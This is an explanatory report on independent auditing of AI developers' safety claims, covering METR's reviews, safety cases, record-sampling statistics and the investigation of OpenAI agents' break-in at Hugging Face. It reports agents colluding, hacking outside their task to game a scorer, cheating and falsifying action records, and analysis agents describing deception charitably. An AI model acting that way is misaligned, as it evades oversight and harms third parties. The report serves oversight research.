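A level 1 auditor can ask for everything on this section's list but must take most of the answers on trust. At level 2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's tests and compares its decision records with its policies, so a developer that sends only its best runs has a fair chance of being caught. The paper projected that level 2 would become practical in early to mid-2026. A reviewer limited to level 1 should still send the full list, because false written answers are riskier for a developer than silence.

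METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and had very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

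METR also had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

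The two sections covered different subjects, so this comparison can't show how much difference the access made. Even a reviewer with deep access may be unable to share what it learns. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could report its more detailed estimates of how fast the company's progress was accelerating.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to hand over everything. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have the model. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law protects some data and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic holds that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

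Attackers also target reviewers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that someone later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But a small nonprofit that holds four developers' secrets is an attractive target, and it has less to spend on security than any of them.

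The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, but nobody knows at the start what that will be. Reviewers face a similar problem when they publish. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator who had recently run a long project with several AI companies complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share.

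It helps to separate what reviewers may read from what they may take away or publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest on-site reading, monitored company devices, and "clean teams" that see confidential material but stay out of decisions where having seen it would create a conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, though only on small systems that were not in production.

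Most of the requests in this section don't involve developers' most valuable secrets. A rival can't build a better model from a monitor's miss rate or a list of overruled recommendations. Training history is the main exception, but the reviewer can often read it on site and publish only what it implies for the safety argument. If a developer refuses a request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make an adverse inference, meaning they assume the missing material would have weakened the developer's case. That inference would be unfair to a developer that gives a specific reason and offers a reasonable substitute.

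### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report is a good example of what reviewers can achieve by asking questions. In the report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The official review began on August 20, 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft, and METR published its findings on October 28.

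METR received the report with and without redactions, the internal critics' draft review, and sample data from earlier tests. It then sent an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. The assumptions included these:

- No training had silently reduced the abilities that Anthropic's safety thresholds measure.
- The model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about and that would substantially affect its dangerous abilities.
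- There was no known reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly clear, faithful or innocent. In particular, training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.
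- Anthropic had shared everything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

A developer that has never looked for a problem can honestly say it knows of none. To address this, the item on deliberate underperformance also covers the developer's monitoring. A reviewer writing a new checklist should likewise require every answer of "no known reason" to include who looked and how.

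After reading the answers, METR made five follow-up requests:

1. How had Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors? Anthropic supplied evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of misbehaviour, but decided that its examples didn't match what the monitors were looking for.
2. What had Anthropic seen of a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and how well had its fixes worked? Anthropic supplied evidence on this too.
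3. How had it calculated the growth in effective compute between models? This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic explained more of its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.
4. How much training pressure could have affected the chain of thought?
5. Had any employee blown the whistle about the risk report or anything it relied on? Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage.

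The whistleblowing answer, at least as METR summarises it, is narrower than the question. An employee could have complained that the risk report was misleading without alleging that anyone had broken the policy. There is no sign that this happened, but a reviewer should compare the wording of each answer with that of the question.

The question about training pressure led to the most important correction. In its checklist answers, Anthropic had said that the pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Probably nobody had checked thoroughly before, since nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. If so, a reviewer who accepted that answer would have relied on a mistake that the developer also believed.

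The correction affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that concealing bad goals might not be a complex task, since a model could learn from training not to write about them. Training pressure on the chain of thought made this more plausible. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

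An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed many of the original criticisms, but the totals don't show how many, because some issues in the final version were new. METR classed none of the final issues as critical, its term for issues likely to change the main conclusion. The reduction reflects improvements to Anthropic's report and doesn't mean that the models became safer.

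To check the answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist responses. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. One interview cannot reveal much, especially since an employee may know about only two or three of the ten assumptions.

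METR had also asked Anthropic to share the checklist responses with its own employees so that they could spot mistakes. This is sensible, but employees who have read the official answers can no longer give an independent account. A reviewer can get both independent accounts and corrections by interviewing employees before the company circulates the answers.

Readers can see the checklist questions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish. METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable on balance. It found that the only redacted details material to its assessment were those comparing Opus 4 and 4.1 with other models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had left out.

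### METR's later proposals

METR has since moved from requesting information about single models to requesting it about whole companies. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to use this information to assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI. This makes sense because a model that is safe under one set of permissions may be dangerous under another, and the company sets the permissions.

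METR now recommends that developers produce and share evidence on three subjects:

- alignment, including internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour
- control, or whether the company's own agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them
- acceleration, or how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI abilities inside the company

The question about suppressed evidence broadens the one that led Anthropic to correct its answer in 2025. The question about acceleration was not on the 2025 checklist. It is useful because a company whose models are improving twice as fast has about half as long to prepare safeguards for the next model.

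An incident investigation covers less ground but needs deeper access. The Decoder describes METR's July 2026 proposal, which asks which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they tried to deceive people or worked together. It also asks whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to:

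- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or reconstruct the incident in its original environment
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour

To investigate still more thoroughly, the developer could train a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

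The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the scope to one week, and allowed three researchers from METR and Redwood into its offices for only a few days. The agents' hacking had gone on for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth. The outside researchers still produced the most comprehensive account of the incident at that point, so an investigation on poor terms can be worth having. But the earlier weeks are more important than the final one for understanding how the behaviour began.

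The case also shows why investigators should ask for raw transcripts as well as summaries. METR used AI models to help analyse the records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". A developer that uses AI to summarise its own incident logs could have the same problem without knowing it.

### A model request

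The request below fits a review of a developer's risk report. An incident investigator would also need to ask for the access that METR describes. The covering letter should set a deadline, require a named person to take responsibility for each answer, and allow "we don't know" and "we won't say" as replies. Otherwise, a developer may guess when it doesn't know the answer, or write something vague when it doesn't want to give one. The developer should also agree to correct any answer it later finds is wrong.

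| Question | Distortion it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly do you claim about safety, for which model versions and conditions, and which claims are load-bearing? | Claims too vague for anyone to disprove |
| 2. For each load-bearing claim, what result would have changed your conclusion, and when did you write that down? | Reinterpreting a bad result afterwards |
| 3. What were the results of every run of the tests you cite, including abandoned runs and unreleased versions? | Reporting the best of many runs |
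| 4. How much time did you spend looking for faults in the tests that the model passed, and in those it failed? | Motivated reasoning |
| 5. What incidents and near misses have you recorded, how did you find them, and how much activity did you check? | Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety |
| 6. What did each stage of training reward, and could any reward have depended on the chain of thought? Who checked? | Training that hides misbehaviour |
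| 7. How does the version we are reviewing differ from those that your customers and staff use? | Testing a different system from the one in use |
| 8. How much activity does each safeguard cover, how often does it miss hard cases, and how quickly does someone respond? | Averages dominated by easy cases, and designs mistaken for practice |
| 9. What did you predict about your last few releases, and what happened? | Overconfidence and the planning fallacy |
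| 10. What did earlier drafts and internal critics say, and how did you respond to each criticism? | Caveats that disappear during editing |
| 11. When in the past year did managers decide against safety or security advice, and why? | Escalation of commitment and commercial pressure |
| 12. What have you withheld from us, and what would your most sceptical employee want us to ask? | Selective disclosure on subjects the reviewer didn't think of |

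## Checking the evidence and the safety argument

A developer that answers every request may send several thousand pages, and the reviewer may have only a few weeks to read them. It helps to break the safety argument into its parts before reading the evidence.

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An argument that holds for an agent that drafts emails can fail once the agent is able to send them.

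### Taking a safety case apart

The reviewer first restates each claim precisely enough that it could be shown to be false, then identifies the claims that the safety argument depends on. For each of those, the reviewer lists possible defeaters, which are facts that would make the claim false or the evidence for it worthless, and looks for evidence of them. If a developer claims that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, the defeaters include a batch of harmful actions that the monitor missed, a mistake in the count, and a reason to think that the test cases were easier than real ones.

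In an invented case, a developer wants an AI agent to maintain its internal software. The agent can read the company's code and propose changes, but it can't put them into service. The developer concludes that the agent is "safe for internal maintenance" and gives four reasons:

1. The agent's account cannot reach customer data.
2. A monitor reads the agent's actions and catches 95% of harmful ones.
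3. An engineer approves every change before it goes into service.
4. The agent attempted no sabotage in 2,000 test tasks.

The reviewer restates the conclusion as "in the next six months, the agent will not expose customer data or cause an outage longer than an hour." The developer won't promise that, but offers "less than a 1% chance" of either. This is already progress because the original conclusion had no number.

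To find which claims the conclusion depends on, the reviewer supposes each one is false and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If the agent sometimes attempts sabotage, the other three protections might still stop it. If its account can reach customer data, engineers won't catch it reading that data, because they see the changes it proposes and not the files it reads. That leaves only the monitor, and a monitor that misses 5% of harmful actions can't support a 1% claim unless such actions are rare. The reviewer should also suppose two claims are false together, since one cause can make both fail. For example, engineers who see no alarm from the monitor may approve a change without reading it.

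| Claim | Possible defeater | Where to look | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to customer data | A permission that nobody listed | The system that enforces permissions | Access to an old backup of customer records |
| Monitor catches 95% | Test cases easier than real sabotage | The cases, and who wrote them | The monitor's own builders wrote all of them |
| Engineer approves changes | Approval without reading | Approval times | Half of the longest changes approved within a minute |
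| No sabotage in tests | An agent that could recognise the test | Chains of thought from the tests | Remarks about being in a test in 3% of runs |

The backup disproves the first claim. The developer can remove the permission in an afternoon, but the reviewer should also ask why nobody had noticed it and whether other agents have it. The approval times don't prove that engineers would miss sabotage. The reviewer could, with the developer's agreement, put harmless faults into some proposed changes and count how many the engineers stop. The other two findings leave doubts that only better tests can settle, so the reviewer would report them as unresolved.

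Some defeaters appear only once people use the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Any argument that the old evaluations covered the likely failures would have been wrong, and reviewers could not have discovered this by rereading the test results. They should therefore check whether any test had predicted the failures in the developer's incident log.

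### The problem of confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thought engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence.

Her argument drew on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years,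 so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting the work without checking it properly.

The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can fail badly, but it doesn't show that engineers would have done better without one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases".

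Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International offer a more detailed remedy in Assurance 2.0, a method they have been developing since 2020. Authors who use it record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, next to that claim in the safety case. They must then answer each doubt with evidence, change the claim or the system, or leave the doubt as a risk that someone has explicitly accepted.

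Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a safe agent would pass a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one 90% of the time. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from the safe agent, so it is weak evidence of safety. If the dangerous agent would pass only 10% of the time, a pass is about ten times as likely from the safe one, but a risk report would record it the same way.

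This answers much of Leveson's objection, but an author can still list weak doubts and refute them impressively. If a safety case records 60 defeaters and none of them led to a change, its authors probably didn't try hard to find serious ones. The reviewer should write some defeaters before reading the developer's list, then check which of them the developer left out.

### Safety cases for AI

Researchers have started to work out what these arguments would look like for AI agents. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers a hypothetical agent that an AI company uses internally. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, builds models to try to steal data and runs them in a copy of the agent's working environment. The argument depends on three explicit claims that a reviewer can challenge: the red team drew out the models' full ability to steal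 data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results.

It is harder to put a number on confidence in the whole argument. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about whether a model could help with cyberattacks. They found confidence difficult to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. A reviewer might still ask for the numbers, mainly because the developer's staff will discover where they disagree when they try to produce them.

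OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposed timing is useful because a review before release comes too late to prevent harm during training.

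卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the main rules:

- The safety case covers the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
- Someone other than the authors writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
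- Auditors get enough access to verify the argument.
- If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, they start a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report addresses confirmation bias directly because someone is assigned to find faults. But that person works for OpenAI and may want a promotion there. The same is true of everyone with a veto, although one veto is harder to override than one vote on a committee. An outside reviewer should ask for the dissent report and the training team's reply before reading the finished safety case, which will probably be worded more confidently than either.

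thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, the company said it had introduced safety cases. It also said that its decisions about risk "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" leaves the company free to skip that review, so an outsider should ask for a list of the decisions the group actually reviewed.

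### Back-checks

A well-organised argument can still depend on a wrong number. An AI reviewer can do back-checks in several ways, and each catches different mistakes.

The easiest way to check the results is to recount them from the raw records, which catches arithmetic errors and missing runs. Running the test again takes more work, but it also catches results that came from luck or from a setting nobody wrote down. If the scoring program has a bug, however, a second run will repeat the error. The reviewer has to write a new test of the same claim to catch a bad test.

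Once the developer has handed over the full list of results, the reviewer should choose which ones to check. Suppose a developer reports 100 results and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks 10 at random has a 67% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 20 raises the chance to 90%. If the developer picks the 20, these probabilities no longer apply, because staff will naturally offer the results they trust most.

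Repeating a test will rarely give exactly the same number, because AI models behave somewhat randomly. Suppose a developer reports that its agent passed 188 of 200 runs, or 94%, and the reviewer gets 180 of 200, or 90%. Chance alone would often produce a four-point gap with samples of this size. A second result of 84% would be much harder to explain by chance, and the reviewer should ask what differed between the two tests. Ideally, the developer and reviewer agree beforehand on how large a gap would need explaining, so that neither can adjust the standard afterwards.

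### How many records to read

For rare misbehaviour, the reviewer needs to know how many records to read before a clean result means anything. Suppose a certain event occurs in a fraction *p* of the records, and the reviewer reads *n* of them at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *p* of not containing the event, so the chance that none of the *n* records contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, that figure must be no more than 5%:

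(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the event occurs once in 1,000 records, *p* is 0.001:

*n* ≥ −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

The reviewer therefore needs 2,995 records. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate, which gives 3,000.

If the reviewer reads 2,995 random records and finds no instance of an event, that event probably occurs in fewer than one record in 1,000. A developer whose agents produce a million records a day could still have hundreds of these events daily.

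The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every event in the records it reads, but a tired person or a credulous AI model will miss some. If the checker notices only half of the events, the effective rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the reviewer needs about twice as many records.

| Share of events the checker notices | Chance of finding one in 2,995 records | Records needed for a 95% chance |
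|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 80% | 91% | 3,744 |
| 50% | 78% | 5,990 |
| 20% | 45% | 14,978 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Reading more records may not help if the sample isn't random. If misbehaviour made runs crash, and the developer supplies only runs that finished normally, the reviewer could read every record supplied and find nothing. Clustering can be just as misleading. Suppose there were 1,000 runs, all the bad records come from one of them, and the reviewer reads 100 records from each of 30 runs chosen at random. The reviewer has read 3,000 records but had only a 3% chance of picking the bad run.

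To draw a proper sample, the reviewer should get an index of every record, choose from it with their own random numbers, and only then receive the records. The index should list roughly as many records as the computing bills imply. Reading records at random is a good way to estimate how common something is. Because a random sample can easily miss the single worst event, the reviewer should also search the records where an agent could have done the most harm, such as those of every action it took with an administrator's permissions.

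### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigators had to deal with most of these problems at once after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their own account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research working under contract, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had originally planned for two. It agreed that they could answer seven questions:

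1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes.

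The official period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one transcript, the record of a single agent's run, from before July 6. In that transcript, the agent had already come across messages that other agents had left for one another. OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the gap, but the investigators had no records to check this against.

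About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not use the research model, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again in a similar situation. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits, or roughly $67,000 per day on site.

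The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. In their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how that scorer worked.

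Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also falsified the recorded details of actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments, apparently aimed at the scorer rather than at people. METR could not rule out larger ones, because they might have been harder to detect.

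### How the investigators tested their own data

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to start, but the resulting set was neither random nor complete.

The investigators checked for gaps in the transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote only three of those. OpenAI, the developer, then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, which confirmed that the investigators' evidence had a serious gap.

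For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for every agent that used the message board. The investigators drew another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them and traced six more to agents in the transcripts. Even with only one untraced message in 100, nearly 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. The sample also couldn't include anything the agents had sent through other channels, although other evidence suggested that this was a small share.

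The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their records. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have omitted this, and readers would not have known. A reviewer who has time for only one statistical check should probably check for missing data.

### Was the investigation independent?

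Critics have said the report should not count as independent, because OpenAI set the questions and dates, could redact non-public information, and would decide whether to invite the investigators back. The first two points are true. METR also says its private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators had to paraphrase the others they used.

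The investigators can reply that, after they complained about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, supplied far more records and answered their questions about how it had chosen the records. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to them in some depth. The report discloses its limits at length, and METR says that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also stands by its substantive claims, although worry about future invitations influenced its drafting.

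The investigation's narrow scope is harder to defend. The Decoder reports that the incident also compromised credentials on four platforms other than Hugging Face, but the investigators were not allowed to assess whether the agents had hacked unrelated targets. They were also not allowed to examine the earlier weeks, and some critics think they should have publicly withdrawn once they saw how much fell outside the agreed dates.

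The investigators would have sent a strong signal by withdrawing, but the public would have had only OpenAI's account. They showed some independence by proving that OpenAI's first set of records was badly incomplete. It seems fair to call their work an independent analysis of questions that OpenAI chose. Readers can learn a good deal from it about what the agents did that week, but very little about why training produced such agents or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

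### When AI reads the records

The three investigators could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but METR says that in practice they had to defer substantially to these agents. About 5% of the agents under investigation had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

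In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that reported this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

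METR found no evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose. A model may simply adopt the point of view of whatever it is reading, as Wijk's remark about credulous analysis suggests. But METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents, and was not confident that it would have caught it. Analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

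These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Much of the message count came from simple text searches, which don't interpret what agents meant. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on a model that tended to describe deception charitably, so it deserves less trust than the count.

METR is surely right that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Reviewers therefore have to work out how to limit the damage from a biased or careless AI reader.

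As one safeguard, a model from another developer can read the same records. It is less likely to share the habits of the agents under review, although it may share some of their blind spots because developers train on much of the same text. If the developer under review refuses to send its secrets to a rival, the reviewer could run another company's downloadable model on the developer's own computers. Where the two models disagree, a person should read the original records.

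People should also read a random sample of the records that the AI cleared, before seeing its summaries. Checking only the flagged records can't reveal what the AI missed. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 transcripts, flags 200 and clears 9,800. People read all 200 and confirm that 150 contain misconduct, then read a random 300 of the cleared ones and find none. By the calculation above, up to about 1% of the cleared transcripts could still contain misconduct, which would be about 97 cases. The AI might therefore have caught only 150 of 247, or 61%. If the reviewer's conclusion requires more certainty than that, people will have to read more of the cleared transcripts.

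A reviewer can measure the AI's miss rate directly by planting transcripts with known misconduct among those it analyzes and counting how many it reports. If it reports 48 of 60, its detection rate is about 80%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Some of the planted transcripts should show an agent describing a harmful action as innocent. The reviewer should check how the AI describes these actions as well as whether it flags them, because otherwise an analysis that mentions a theft but calls it diagnostics would count as a detection.

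Known answers used to test a method have to include hard cases. The investigators reconstructed when each agent acted, and tested their method by hiding times they already knew and estimating them again. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but most of the known times were easy to estimate because they tended to cluster together, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, which gave them a small outside check.

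The wording of the question also affects the model's answer. Asking "How concerning is this?" encourages the model to make excuses. It is safer to ask whether the agent's description of a change matched what the change did, and to require the exact passage that supports the answer so that a person can check it in a minute. METR got somewhat better results by adjusting its prompts but still expected to have missed some errors.

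None of this helps if an agent has altered the record before anyone reads it. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. A reviewer should find out whether the developer started doing this before the period under review, and compare a sample of the transcripts with logs from a separate system that the agents could not reach.

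## Finding concerns that staff are withholding

An engineer may think the monitor's test cases were too easy and decide not to mention it. Logs and transcripts record what agents did, so they won't show this concern. It may not be written down anywhere else either, in which case the reviewer can learn of it only from someone who holds it.

### Why people keep quiet

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from a range of industries. Thirty-four of them, or 85%, could recall at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Twelve feared that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers, and eleven feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would change nothing, nine feared retaliation, and eight didn't want to harm somebody else. (People could give more than one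 reason.)

The sample was small, and people were counted if they had stayed silent even once in their career. Many of the issues concerned a colleague's performance, not safety. The reasons for silence are still useful to a reviewer, because a promise that nobody will lose their job addresses only one of them.

An AI developer's staff may also stay silent out of loyalty. Someone who believes their company is more careful than its rivals could worry that a harsh review would help those rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

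There is better evidence about futility, the belief that speaking up won't change anything. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29, 2026. Citing the New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Colleagues who heard this reply may have concluded that there was no point in raising concerns themselves. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

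Employees who are willing to talk may stay silent because they are unsure what they are allowed to say. Most have signed a confidentiality agreement, and few know whether it covers a monitor's miss rate. They could be dismissed for guessing wrong, so a cautious person will say less than the agreement allows.

### Pressure on Boeing's certification staff

Some Boeing employees have a job much like a reviewer's. Boeing pays their salaries, but they check its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which authorises them to do certification work. When Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while seeking certification of the 737 MAX, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. The House transportation committee published both figures in its 2020 report on the aircraft, after two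 crashes had killed 346 people.

The FAA interviewed 32 of about 1,400 such employees in 2021, and about 35% of them described pressure or similar obstacles to independent work. With so few interviews, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 52%, even if the FAA chose the 32 at random. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether the pressure had eased. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this work, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some, for example in decisions about salaries.

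Boeing had the results of its 2016 staff survey almost two years before the first crash. An outside reviewer who asked for them could have learned that staff felt pressured, though this would not have proved there was a hidden defect. A reviewer of an AI developer should request every staff survey from the past few years, with the exact questions and the results for each team.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

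Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

According to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a news site claimed on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the suspected leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood, who had helped METR with its investigation. OpenAI dismissed all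 three researchers a week later.

The Indian Express (2026), KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the Journal reported the researchers' posts and statements about their dismissals.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
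| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he had permission to speak to Greenblatt |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

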